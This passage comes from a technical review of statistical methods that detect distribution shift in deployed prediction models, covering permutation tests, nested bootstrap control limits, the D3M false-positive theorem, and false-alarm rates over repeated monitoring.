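A permutation test, such as the one in SWIFT, restores the rank argument by applying it to individual inputs instead of batches. If nothing has shifted, the m deployment inputs and the N held-out inputs are all independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. Comparing the batch with random splits of the combined inputs therefore gives an average false positive rate of at most α for any pool size and any statistic, provided the pool was not used to fit the monitor.

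We can compute the test exactly for the pool with 16 disagreements. If a batch of 50 patients contains eight disagreements, the mixture has 24 among 250 patients. A random group of 50 from the mixture contains at least eight of them 7.9% of the time, so there is no alarm. If the batch contains nine, the mixture has 25 and the probability is 3.8%, so the alarm goes off. The bootstrap threshold would have triggered an alarm at eight, and requiring nine lowers this hospital's true false positive rate from 12.2% to 5.8%.

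When the test statistic is an average, a permutation test gives nearly the same decisions as a threshold widened by √(1 + m/N), where m is the batch size and N is the pool size, so its false positive rate for a particular pool can still be well above 5%. A hospital that compares every new batch with the same 200 patients repeats the same sampling error each time.

The monitor must also keep the held-out data, which privacy rules may restrict, and repeat the calculation for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues used permutation tests for some of the methods they compared with D3M, including one that measures similarity with a learned neural network. For D3M, a designer could store the network's mean and variance for each logit instead of the held-out records. That is four numbers per patient for a model with two classes. These numbers could still be sensitive, but they reveal much less than a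 full record.

CALD would need to fine-tune its decoder again for each random split, so 1,000 splits with TabPFN would take 2 hours and 20 minutes for each new batch, which might be acceptable for a weekly check. Detectron would need up to 5,000 classifiers per batch.

### Wu and Apley's nested bootstrap

A designer with little data may not want to reserve a held-out pool. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) uses the same examples to train the model and set the threshold, or control limit. Its monitor needs labels and looks for changes in P(Y | X), including those that leave the inputs unchanged, so it solves a different problem from Detectron, D3M and CALD.

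The monitor works with score vectors. The score vector of a labeled example is the gradient of its log-likelihood, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to fit that example better. Once training has finished, these vectors average to zero over the training data. If the relationship between X and Y later changes, new examples tend to pull the parameters in a consistent direction. To detect this, the monitor updates a moving average z after each score s:

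zᵢ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁.

It raises an alarm when T² exceeds the control limit. T² is the squared distance of z from zero, adjusted for the variances and correlations of the scores.

With λ = 0.01, the moving average eventually has the same variance as an ordinary average of about 199 scores, so 199 plays the role of m. The n training examples play the role of the pool. They determine the model's parameters only approximately, and this error moves the average of future scores away from zero. After the moving average has settled, its variance, measured in units of the variance of one score, is approximately

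λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n.

This has the same form as 1/m + 1/N. A single bootstrap that keeps the model fixed and resamples only the scores would reproduce the first term and miss the second, so it would set the limit too low. The nested bootstrap uses two loops to reproduce both:

1. The outer loop draws n training examples with replacement and refits the model to them, with the same tuning settings as the original. This imitates the error in the fitted parameters. Each example has a probability of about 1/e, or 36.8%, of being left out of the draw.
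2. The inner loop draws scores with replacement from the left-out examples and runs the moving average on them. The refitted model hasn't seen these examples, so they can stand in for future data.
3. After all the loops, the control limit is the 1 − α quantile of the T² values from every inner run. The calculation gives a separate limit for each time step, because the moving average starts at zero and varies less at first.

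Without a correction, this procedure overstates the variability. The left-out set contains only 0.368n examples, so its average has a random error with variance 1/(0.368n), or about 2.72/n. Real future data don't come from such a small set. The variance in the simulation is therefore λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n. The theorem in the paper shows that the plain nested version overstates the variability, although the abstract describes it as understating it. Wu and Apley report that uncorrected limits were typically "far too large".

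They correct this by dividing each simulated moving average by √k, where, after the moving average has settled,

k = (λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n) / (λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n).

For λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, k is about 1.25, so the uncorrected limit on T² would be roughly 25% too high. For a model with two coefficients and a target rate of 0.1%, this error would reduce the false positive rate to about 0.02% and make real changes harder to detect. Wu and Apley call the correction "632-like" because it depends on the 63.2% of examples that appear in a bootstrap sample. Efron's older correction for estimates of prediction error also depends on this percentage.

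The first test used a linear model with 2,000 training examples, 100 outer rounds and 200 inner rounds. The target false positive rate was 0.1% at each time step, and with no shift, the measured rate stayed close to it. An earlier method, which fits the model to half the data and sets the limit from the T² values of the other half, had a false positive rate above 6%. The test was repeated only 50 times, enough to detect a rate of 6% but too few to measure 0.1% precisely at any one time step.

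A second test provides better evidence. It used a small neural network that predicted the energy of two masses connected by springs, with 3,000 training examples and 8,000 repetitions. The nested bootstrap kept the false positive rate close to or below 0.1% at both noise levels. At the lower noise level, the earlier method's rate was nearly 100 times the target.

Most of that difference probably has causes other than the m/N effect. In the linear example, the earlier method had 1,000 examples to set its limit. With an effective batch of 199, the error in the average of those examples would by itself raise a rate of 0.1% to only about 0.3%. The larger problem is that 1,000 examples are equivalent to about five separate batches, far too few to locate a value that should be exceeded once in 1,000 times. Wu and Apley say that the earlier method needs at least 10,000 examples for this target and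 is much more accurate at 1%. The earlier method also uses a constant limit, while theirs changes with time.

The nested bootstrap is fast enough for models of this size. Setting the limits for the neural network took 3.2 minutes, or about 0.7 minutes with the outer loop divided among ten parallel tasks. But it refitted the network 50 times, which would be impractical for a model that takes days to train. The method also doesn't apply directly to tree models, because they have no suitable gradient. For a disagreement monitor on a fixed model, the calibration bootstrap is simpler. It keeps the deployed model unchanged and draws its test batches from the whole original pool, so it needs no refits or correction for left-out examples.

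## What the false positive theorem for D3M proves

The guarantees so far apply when nothing has changed. A hospital would also like few alarms when its patients change in ways that don't hurt the model. Nguyen and colleagues give a theorem that limits D3M's false positive rate under such benign shifts, but it covers an idealized version of D3M and defines "benign" by disagreement between classifiers, not by accuracy.

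### The idealized algorithm

The theorem assumes two classes and a fixed rule g that assigns the true labels. The deployed classifier f belongs to a set H of possible classifiers. H_p is the set of all classifiers in H, including f, whose error rate on the training distribution P is at most a tolerance ε_f. Idealized D3M sets its threshold and tests batches in the usual way, except that every calibration batch is a fresh draw from P and an exact search of H_p finds φ, the largest share of a batch on which any classifier in H_p disagrees with f.

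The theory describes H_p by two numbers. ε_p is the highest rate at which any classifier in H_p disagrees with f on P, and ε_q is the highest such rate on the deployment distribution Q.

Suppose patients' severity scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and exactly those who score above 50 die. Each classifier in H predicts death above some cutoff, and f uses the correct cutoff of 50. With a tolerance of 5%, H_p contains the classifiers with cutoffs from 45 to 55. Those with cutoffs of 45 and 55 each disagree with f on 5% of patients, so ε_p = 5%. If patients who score between 45 and 55 become half as common, ε_q is 2.5%.

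### The bound and its proof

A shift counts as deteriorating if at least one classifier in H_p disagrees with f more often on Q than on P. If there is no such classifier, the shift is benign, and ε_q cannot exceed ε_p. Theorem A.3 says that under a benign shift with ε_q < ε_p, the false positive rate is at most

γ + (1 − γ) · O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

for a chosen γ ≤ α, if the batch is large enough. Here n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin and d is the VC dimension of H. The required batch size falls to zero at γ = α, which gives Corollary A.4, a limit for any batch size:

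α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−nε₀² + d)).

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) defines it as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can "shatter", or label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give one patient either label, but with two patients they can never predict death for the one with the lower score and survival for the other.

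The safety margin is there because the search sees only training data, and a classifier can do better on n examples than on the whole distribution. The search therefore accepts only classifiers with a training error of at most ε_f − ε₀. The proof goes like this:

1. Let h be the classifier that the search picks on the deployment batch. With some probability r, its true error exceeds ε_f, so it lies outside H_p. The proof counts every such case as a false alarm.
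2. For this to happen, some classifier's true error must exceed its training error by at least ε₀. A standard result in learning theory bounds the probability of that by a constant times exp(−nε₀² + d).
3. If h does lie in H_p, call the probability of an alarm γ.
4. The total is at most r + (1 − r)γ, which equals γ + (1 − γ)r. With γ = 5% and r = 1%, it is 5.95%.
5. The remaining task is to show that γ is at most α when the shift is benign.

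If Q = P, the theorem adds nothing to the rank argument, which already bounds the false positive rate with no dependence on n or d. The exponential term appears only because the proof assumes that calibration discards classifiers outside H_p while deployment does not. The theorem would add control of the false positive rate when the inputs have changed.

In the severity example, this control is strong. For batches of 50, the 95% quantile is six disagreements, and 2.3% of unshifted batches exceed it. When borderline patients become half as common, only about 0.05% of batches exceed it.

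### The threshold in the proof

The proof assumes the threshold is the exact 1 − α quantile for batches from P. It therefore leaves out the error from a finite number of rounds and the usually larger error from a finite held-out pool.

Step 5 has a more serious gap. To limit alarms on Q, the proof must show that the threshold is high enough. Its lemma shows that on most batches from P, no classifier in H_p disagrees with f on much more than a share ε_p of the inputs. So the threshold is not much higher than ε_p, but the proof then uses the same value as a lower bound.

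For example, suppose f is always right and H contains f and ten alternatives. In the training distribution, all ten disagree with f on the same group of patients, who make up 10% of admissions. Then ten new groups, each making up 10% of admissions, replace all the old patients, and each alternative disagrees with f on a different new group. Every alternative still disagrees with f on exactly 10% of patients, so the shift is benign, and f is still always right.

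For an unshifted batch of 50, the highest disagreement is a single binomial count, which exceeds the threshold of nine in 2.5% of batches. After the shift, it is the highest of ten such counts and exceeds nine in about 23% of batches. With very large batches, the false positive rate at a nominal level of 5% rises above 40%. Corollary A.4 would limit this rate to barely more than 5% given enough training data, so the corollary can't be correct as stated. Making each new group slightly smaller than 10%, so that ε_q < ε_p as Theorem A.3 requires, barely changes the result for batches of 50.

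One can repair the argument when ε_p is clearly larger than ε_q. The threshold for large batches is then close to ε_p or higher, while disagreement on Q stays close to ε_q or lower. This takes a batch size of at least the order of

(d_p + ln(1/γ)) / (ε_p − ε_q)²,

where d_p is the VC dimension of H_p. So larger batches do protect against false alarms under a shift that clearly reduces disagreement, but the guarantee for every benign shift and every batch size is lost.

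### The training data it takes

The exponential term is small only if nε₀² is well above d. Take n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and ε₀ = 0.05. Then nε₀² = 125. Ignoring the constant in front, the term is 0.7% for d = 120 and 100% for d = 125. For d = 126 it is 272%, which is no limit at all. (Standard versions of the learning-theory result also have a constant inside the exponent, which can move this boundary.)

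Even small neural networks can have a VC dimension above 125. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that a network with one input and one hidden layer of k ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, has a VC dimension of exactly k + 1. A network with 125 units therefore has a VC dimension of 126, and adding inputs cannot lower it. Deeper networks can have much larger VC dimensions. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is at most of order WL log W, and that some of these networks come close to this limit.

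Nguyen and colleagues point out that many practical systems use linear models or forests, whose VC dimension is more manageable. But the bound would be hard to use for their own hospital data even with a linear model. The data have 900 features per patient, so a linear classifier would have a VC dimension of 901. With 72,316 training patients, nε₀² exceeds 901 only if ε₀ is above 11%, and the tolerance ε_f must be at least as large as ε₀. About 4% of the training patients died, so H_p would have to admit classifiers with much higher error rates than a rule that predicts survival for everyone.

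The hospital model was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units, which can represent any linear classifier and many nonlinear ones. If its VC dimension is higher than the number of training patients, which seems likely, no value of ε₀ makes the bound useful. When the bound is above 100%, the false positive rate may still be low, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

### Which shifts count as benign

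Suppose borderline patients in the severity example become twice as common instead of half as common. The cutoffs of 45 and 55 now each disagree with f on 10% of patients, so ε_q = 10% and the shift counts as deteriorating. Idealized D3M raises an alarm on about 42% of batches of 50. But f still uses the correct cutoff, so it makes no mistakes. These alarms are false if judged by accuracy, but they count as correct detections under the theorem.

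If the true rule g belongs to H and has not changed, a shift that is benign in the theorem's sense cannot reduce f's accuracy. Any shift that makes f less accurate counts as deteriorating, because g is itself a member of H_p and disagrees with f more often after the shift. This guarantee does not hold if H is too simple to contain g.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a condition under which disagreement and loss of accuracy should be equivalent. Let κ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The condition requires the probability that a classifier h disagrees with f to rise by at least 2(κ + ε) from P to Q, where ε is a small error rate. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition.

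When the class H is flexible, few shifts are benign. Suppose f is wrong on 3% of training patients, the tolerance is 4%, and patients aged 60 or 61 rise from 0.8% of admissions to 1.6%. A classifier that copies f but reverses its predictions for this age group has an error of at most 3.8% on P, so it belongs to H_p if H contains it. Its disagreement with f doubles under the shift, which therefore counts as deteriorating even if f predicts well for these patients. A large network could represent such a classifier for almost any group that has grown, so the false positive theorem would cover almost nothing beyond Q = P.

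No definition based on accuracy could fix this without labels. In the earlier example, the model is trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and two rules agree on those patients but not on 85-year-olds. The training data, the model and the new inputs are the same whichever rule is true, so any label-free monitor has the same alarm rate either way. If it detects the failure under one rule, it raises false alarms equally often under the other. CALD, whose anchor loss can also fall under harmless shifts, has a similar limit. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor of its kind can be perfectly calibrated to harm, and they make no guarantee for CALD under harmless shifts.

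### Harmful shifts that idealized D3M misses

Theorem A.5 gives a matching guarantee for detection. Let ξ be the largest rise in disagreement, from P to Q, of any single classifier in H_p. If ε_q > ε_p, the detection rate is at least

(1 − β) · (1 − O(exp(−nε₀² + d)))

for batches of at least the order of

((1 + √δ) / (ξ − 2ε_f))² · (d_p + ln(1/β)),

where β is the chance of a miss that the designer accepts, and δ = 1 when β = α. The term 2ε_f is the familiar limit on how often two classifiers with errors of at most ε_f can disagree on P. If ξ is 30%, raising ε_f from 5% to 10% quadruples the required batch size. On the heart-disease data, D3M's classifier was right for only 76% of in-distribution patients, so ε_f is at least 24%. The formula then applies only if some classifier's disagreement rises by more than 48 percentage points.

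A shift can be deteriorating even when ε_q ≤ ε_p. In this case, the detection rate is only of order α by Theorem A.6, so the monitor detects the harm about as often as it raises false alarms.

This can happen when the deployed classifier already makes some errors before the shift. Suppose f uses a cutoff of 54 in the severity example, while the true cutoff is still 50. It is wrong on 4% of patients, within the 5% tolerance. The cutoff of 45 disagrees with f on everyone between 45 and 54, so ε_p = 9%. Then patients between 45 and 50 stop arriving, and those between 50 and 54 double from 4% to 8% of admissions. The error rate of f doubles to 8%, but ε_q is 8%, which is lower than ε_p. With batches of 50, the monitor raises an alarm on 3.3% of unshifted batches and 1.7% of shifted ones. Larger batches make an alarm on shifted data even less likely.

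Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a better classifier, which would help here. If f had used a cutoff of 51, the same shift would have raised the largest disagreement from 6% to 7%, which the monitor could detect with enough data. The proof of Theorem A.6 treats an upper limit on α as α itself, so "order α" may hide a large factor for a flexible class.

### From the ideal search to posterior sampling

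The implemented D3M replaces the search of H_p with labels sampled from a Bayesian model, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these samples behave like members of H_p. On the heart-disease data, the sample with the highest disagreement was right on only 65% of the training examples, while the model was right on 76% of the validation data. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 55% and 70%. These samples are too inaccurate to belong to H_p, so neither the false positive theorem nor the detection theorem applies directly.

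They compare the method to a "miscalibrated balance scale", since the same bias affects calibration and deployment. This reasoning is sound when Q = P, because the values come from the same procedure applied to the same kind of data. Under a benign shift, however, the bias may not cancel. For example, an increase in borderline patients can lower the model's confidence and raise φ without making its predictions less accurate.

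A fully Bayesian network, which treats the weights in every layer as uncertain, would come closer to the ideal search. On the heart-disease data, its in-distribution disagreement averaged 30%, compared with 44% for the implemented version. But each reference value took about 17 minutes to compute, so the usual 1,000 would take almost 12 days.

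## Testing many batches over time

A hospital that installs a monitor will test a new batch every day or every week for years, but the guarantee for independent calibration batches covers only one batch. If the threshold stays fixed and the deployment batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T batches is

1 − (1 − α)ᵀ,

where α is the threshold's true false positive rate.

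| False positive rate per batch | Chance of a false alarm in 52 weekly batches | Chance in 365 daily batches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 41% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.014% | 0.7% | 5% |

A hospital that tests weekly and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per batch. Few held-out pools are large enough to estimate such an extreme quantile. Suppose the calibration batches are independent and the monitor raises an alarm only when a new batch exceeds all B of their values. By the rank argument, the chance that at least one of T unshifted batches raises an alarm is T/(B + T). To keep that chance at or below 5% for a year of weekly tests, B must be at least 19 × 52 = 988. With batches of 50, that requires 49,400 held-out patients. With the 50 rounds that Nguyen and colleagues used for CALD, the chance would be 52/102,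 or 51%, even under this strictest rule.

The bootstrap can produce a 99.9% quantile from any pool, but with batches of 50 and a pool of 200, finite-pool error raises the false-alarm rate from a nominal 0.1% to about 0.29%. This estimate relies on a normal approximation, which is least accurate in the far tail.

Accumulated false alarms can make a monitor seem better at detecting shifts than it is. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on 800 data streams that shifted partway through. All 800 eventually triggered an alarm, but 68 of the alarms came before the shift began, and in 45 cases a matching stream with no shift also triggered one.

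### Expected run time

For a monitor that never stops, it is often more useful to ask how long it will run before its first false alarm. If each batch triggers one with probability α, the first false alarm comes at batch t with probability

(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ · α.

This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is the expected run time. The easiest way to calculate the mean is to add up the chances that the monitor is still silent after 0, 1, 2 and more batches:

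1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … = 1/α.

A weekly monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore runs for an average of 20 weeks before a false alarm. More than half of such monitors raise one by week 14, but a few long runs raise the average. For the same reason, a monitor with an expected run time of one year still has a 64% chance of a false alarm within 52 weeks. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an expected run time of about 19 years.

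The geometric distribution is also memoryless. A monitor that has raised no alarms for a year has the same chance of a false alarm next week as it had in its first week, so staff can interpret an alarm the same way whenever it comes.

### The same estimated threshold every week

In the formula 1/α, α is the threshold's true false positive rate, so how often a monitor raises false alarms depends on chance in a single calibration. With 100 independent calibration batches and a nominal level of 5%, one hospital in twenty gets an expected run time of about 11 weeks or less, and one in twenty gets more than 50 weeks. Bootstrap thresholds from small pools vary even more. In the earlier example with 200 held-out patients, a pool with 16 disagreements gives an expected run time of 8 weeks, while one with 24 gives about two years.

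The average time to a first false alarm across hospitals can be very misleading. Suppose each hospital sets its threshold at the highest of 20 independent values. The chance of no false alarm in t weeks is 20/(20 + t), so half of the hospitals have a false alarm within 20 weeks. Yet the average time is infinite, because a few hospitals happen to get thresholds that almost no batch will exceed.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied this problem for the charts that factories and hospitals use to monitor a process. One of their examples is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates a running total S after each observation X:

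Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ̂ − Δ/2).

Here μ̂ is the estimated normal mean and Δ is the size of shift the chart should detect. They set the threshold for an expected run time of 100 observations. When they estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 past observations, more than a fifth of the charts had an expected run time below 50. Adjusting the threshold so that the average over all charts equals 100 makes this slightly worse, because long runs dominate the average and the adjustment allows more short ones.

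Their remedy resembles the calibration bootstrap. They draw simulated data sets from the past data, measure how far the threshold chosen from each one falls below the threshold it needed, and raise the actual threshold enough to cover 90% of these errors. In their simulations, about 90% of the adjusted charts had an expected run time of at least 100, and real shifts took only slightly longer to detect.

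This success may not carry over to Detectron, D3M or CALD. A monitor that judges each batch separately depends heavily on the tail of its reference distribution, and Gandy and Kvaløy warn that resampling a small data set estimates the tail poorly. For such monitors they mainly recommend simulating from a fitted parametric distribution, such as a normal distribution, but disagreement statistics have no such parametric form.

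### Overlapping windows

Testing separate batches also requires choosing a batch size. Seldon's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset*, a worked example for the software library Alibi Detect, explains that small batches miss slight shifts, while large ones delay the response to severe shifts. The alternative is to keep a window of the latest W inputs and test it every time a new input arrives.

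Two successive windows of 25 inputs share 24 of them, so their averages have a correlation of 0.96. If φ is such an average and is roughly normal, and the first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then the second test has a 77% chance of a false alarm when the first raised one, and only about a 1.2% chance when it didn't. The formulas 1/α and 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ assume independent tests, so they don't apply to this kind of monitor.

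*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) shows how to restore a constant false alarm rate. The user chooses an expected run time μ, and the method sets α = 1/μ. It then searches for thresholds at which each step has probability α of raising a false alarm, given that no earlier step raised one.

The calibration simulates many short streams from N held-out reference inputs:

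1. Split the reference inputs at random into a stream of 2W − 1 inputs and a comparison set containing the rest.
2. Slide a window of W inputs along the stream. It fits in W positions. At each one, compute the distance between the window and the comparison set.
3. Repeat with new random splits to get B simulated streams.
4. Set the first threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the B distances for the first position, and discard the streams that exceed it.
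5. Set the second threshold at the same quantile of the distances for the second position, using only the remaining streams. Continue until there are W thresholds.
6. In deployment, use the thresholds in order, then keep the last one for all later steps.

With W = 3, each stream has five inputs, and the windows cover inputs 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. If B = 10,000 and μ = 100, the first threshold removes 100 streams, the second removes 99 of the remaining 9,900, and the third removes 98. Discarding these streams leaves only those in which a monitor would have reached the next step without an alarm. Each split keeps the window and the comparison set separate, which avoids the copies that distort distances when a designer draws with replacement.

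Cobb and colleagues argue that the threshold stops changing after W tests, because by then the inputs in the window have been included in as many tests without an alarm as they ever will be. This is only approximately true, since older tests still have an indirect effect. For example, if a monitor flips a fair coin at each step and raises an alarm when the last two flips are both heads, the chance of an alarm, given no earlier alarm, is 1/4 on the first test, 1/6 on the second and 1/5 on the third, even though W is only 2. The discrepancy is much smaller when alarms are rare.

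Testing normally cannot start until a window is full. To avoid this wait, the method can fill the first window with reference inputs from outside the comparison set. If those inputs trigger an alarm by themselves, it selects new ones.

### How accurate the run times were

Cobb and colleagues compared their method with two earlier detectors, using 1,000 reference inputs, 25,000 simulated streams and a window size of 25. They ran one set of tests on data from a 20-dimensional normal distribution and another on points spread evenly over a square. For each setting and each target run time (128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps), they averaged 50,000 run times without any shift. The table gives the average gap between the actual and target run times, as a share of the target.

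| Distance measure | Method | Normal data | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Earlier detector, threshold from a large-sample formula | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | New thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Squared difference in density | Earlier detector, one bootstrap threshold | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| Squared difference in density | New thresholds | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The error of the large-sample formula was hard to predict. On the square, the detector ran about 30% too long before a false alarm when the target was 128 steps, and about 30% too short when it was 1,024. The original version of the other earlier detector ran so long without a false alarm that the experiments could not finish, so the researchers had to cut its comparison set to 25 inputs. The comparison therefore favors that detector.

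The better calibration did not slow detection. At equal run times, the two detectors based on maximum mean discrepancy responded equally fast to each of the four shifts tested.

In a more realistic test, Cobb and colleagues used tissue scans from three hospitals as the reference data and a change to a fourth hospital as the shift. The window held 100 scans, and the target average run time without a shift was 5,000 steps. The actual average was 4,949, 1% too short. After the change, the detector took 53 scans on average to raise an alarm, so typically only about half the scans in the window were from the new hospital.

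These averages cover many different reference sets (100 in the first experiments), so they don't show how far a single detector can be from its target. Suppose φ is the difference between the window's average and the comparison set's average. With 1,000 reference inputs and windows of 25, sampling error in one reference set out of twenty would leave the detector with roughly 500 steps or fewer instead of its target of 1,024. Gandy and Kvaløy's concern about individual monitors therefore still applies.

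The method works in principle for any statistic, but it needs W values of φ for each simulated stream. For CALD with windows of 128 rows, 1,000 streams would take 128,000 rounds of fine-tuning, or about 12 days with TabPFN. D3M would be a better candidate because it can store its network's output for each patient and repeat only the random draws.

### The settings in Alibi Detect

Alibi Detect includes these detectors. The user supplies reference data, a window size and an expected run time in place of a false positive rate. Seldon's code sets the rate to 1 divided by the expected run time, and uses the last threshold after the first W steps. The maximum mean discrepancy detector follows the steps above, with streams of 2W − 1 inputs. It also redraws the initial split until the starting window gives no alarm.

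The default number of simulated streams, B, is 1,000. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.base_online*, a reference page for the library, advises using at least ten times as many streams as the expected run time. This helps because a threshold for a run time of μ depends on the most extreme B/μ streams. There is only one such stream when B = μ and about ten when B = 10μ, which still leaves a simulation error of about 32% in the false positive rate.

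The default of 1,000 simulated streams is thus suitable for expected run times up to about 100 inputs, which is very short for most deployments. A hospital that admits 20 patients a day and wants one false alarm a year needs an expected run time of 7,300 patients. With 1,000 streams, the threshold would be close to the highest simulated value, and the false positive rate would be about 0.1% per patient, or about seven false alarms a year. To follow Seldon's advice, the hospital would need 73,000 simulated streams. It would also need about 73,000 reference patients to follow the recommendation in the wine example, which is to have about ten times as many reference inputs as the expected run time.

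Checking the result also takes many runs. The wine example uses a target of 50 steps and averages 250 runs on unshifted data, but the average still has a standard error of about three steps. A hospital watching one monitor with an expected run time of a year could wait a decade and still have a very rough estimate of that run time.

### Betting that the data have changed

Another approach replaces the simulated threshold with a mathematical limit on how fast evidence can build up. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a monitor that places imaginary bets and needs no labels. Before each new input Xₜ, it uses past inputs to choose a function fₜ that should be higher after a shift. Its return is

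rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − (average of fₜ over a calibration set).

It adds one dollar to its wealth M at every step and bets a fraction λ of the total:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ).

The monitor invests one dollar per step, and the alarm goes off when its wealth M reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, the bets are fair, so the expected wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of dollars invested, which equals the expected number of steps. The expected run time is therefore at least 1/α steps.

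For an expected run time of at least 1,000, the alarm goes off when M reaches 1,000. Suppose that after a shift every input scores 0.9, compared with a calibration average of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and M grows from zero to 1,000 in 29 steps.

The argument still holds if the function changes at every step, provided that the function doesn't depend on the calibration set. This lets the monitor learn what kind of shift is happening. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and monitors that learned from the stream detected the increase faster than those with a fixed measure.

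An average estimated from a finite calibration set is slightly wrong, which can make the bets favorable even without a shift. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove the limit only as the calibration set grows. In their tests, 30 calibration examples were enough to keep average run times at or above the target. But these run times are again averaged over calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set could have a much shorter run time.

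### A limit on ever raising a false alarm

Any monitor with a constant false alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm. A stricter guarantee limits the chance that it ever does so. If its bets were fair, the betting monitor could offer this guarantee by starting with one dollar and adding no more. The chance of its wealth ever reaching 1/α dollars would then be at most α. But it might lose most of that dollar before a shift occurs and take a long time to recover.

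The simplest way to get the stricter guarantee from ordinary tests is to divide the total allowance δ among them. If test i receives 6δ/(π²i²), the shares add up to δ over an infinite number of tests. With δ = 5%, the 52nd weekly test gets only 0.001%, and estimating that quantile would take about 90,000 independent calibration batches.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this division by combining the evidence from all steps, but they need true labels. They monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss, such as its error rate. Their method calculates

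- an upper limit U on the risk in the original data, which is wrong with probability at most δ/2, and
- a lower limit Lₜ on the average risk since deployment, updated after each new label. The probability that it is ever wrong, at any step, is at most δ/2.

The alarm goes off when Lₜ exceeds U plus a tolerance, for example five percentage points. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, both on unshifted data and under shifts that keep the average risk within the tolerance. No label-free monitor can guarantee this. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points, several easily visible distortions did not trigger the alarm consistently. Moving the digits sideways looked harmless but hurt the model's performance most, and it consistently triggered the alarm.

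The guarantee requires labels and also delays the alarm. With 1,000 original examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured risk, so an alarm with a five-point tolerance required a lower limit at least 7.5 points above the measured risk. Averaging all results since deployment can add a longer delay. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 patients and 20% afterwards, the average doesn't pass 15% until another 1,000 patients have arrived.

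Starting a new test at every step avoids diluting the evidence in this way, but it weakens the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the expected run time is then at least 1/δ. For δ = 5%, that bound is only 20 steps, so a designer who wants 1,000 must set δ to 0.1%.

### Combining a few labels with predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the same guarantee but tries to get more from each label. A second model, or the deployed model itself, predicts labels for the unlabeled inputs. The method estimates the risk at each step as

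true loss on labeled inputs + η · (predicted loss on unlabeled inputs − predicted loss on labeled inputs),

where each loss is an average, "predicted loss" means the loss measured against the predicted labels, and η sets how much the estimate relies on them.

Suppose η = 1 and the predicted labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabeled inputs. On the labeled inputs they imply 14%, but the true error rate is 18%. The estimate is 18% + 12% − 14% = 16%. Bad predictions don't bias this estimate, because on average their errors cancel between the labeled and unlabeled inputs. The false alarm guarantee therefore requires no assumption about the second model's accuracy.

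The main experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs per step. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, far more lenient than 5%.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

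Predictions shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the image test and from 250 to 220 in the other. They saved few labels, about 40 out of 800 in the image test and 30 out of 530 in the other. A monitor with no labels did not raise an alarm during the image test.

More accurate predictions led to earlier alarms. In the question-answering test, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supplied the predicted labels, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These runs adjusted η using past data. With η fixed at 1, the small model's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with labels only.

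Predictions can even slow detection. An ordinary error rate lies between 0 and 1, but with η = 1 the estimate can be anywhere from −1 to 2, and the lower limit has to allow for this. The predictions shorten the delay only if they reduce the estimate's random variation enough to compensate for the wider range.

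## When deployment batches are not independent draws from the held-out distribution

The bootstrap draws each calibration batch at random from the whole held-out pool, so 50 resampled patients may come from a dozen wards and include both January and July admissions. A real batch is usually more uniform. It may hold one week's admissions, one ward's patients or one company's users. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, call such departures from independent sampling "the norm rather than the exception". Their examples include an application that different age groups use at different times of the week and a search engine that receives a surge of similar queries after a news story.

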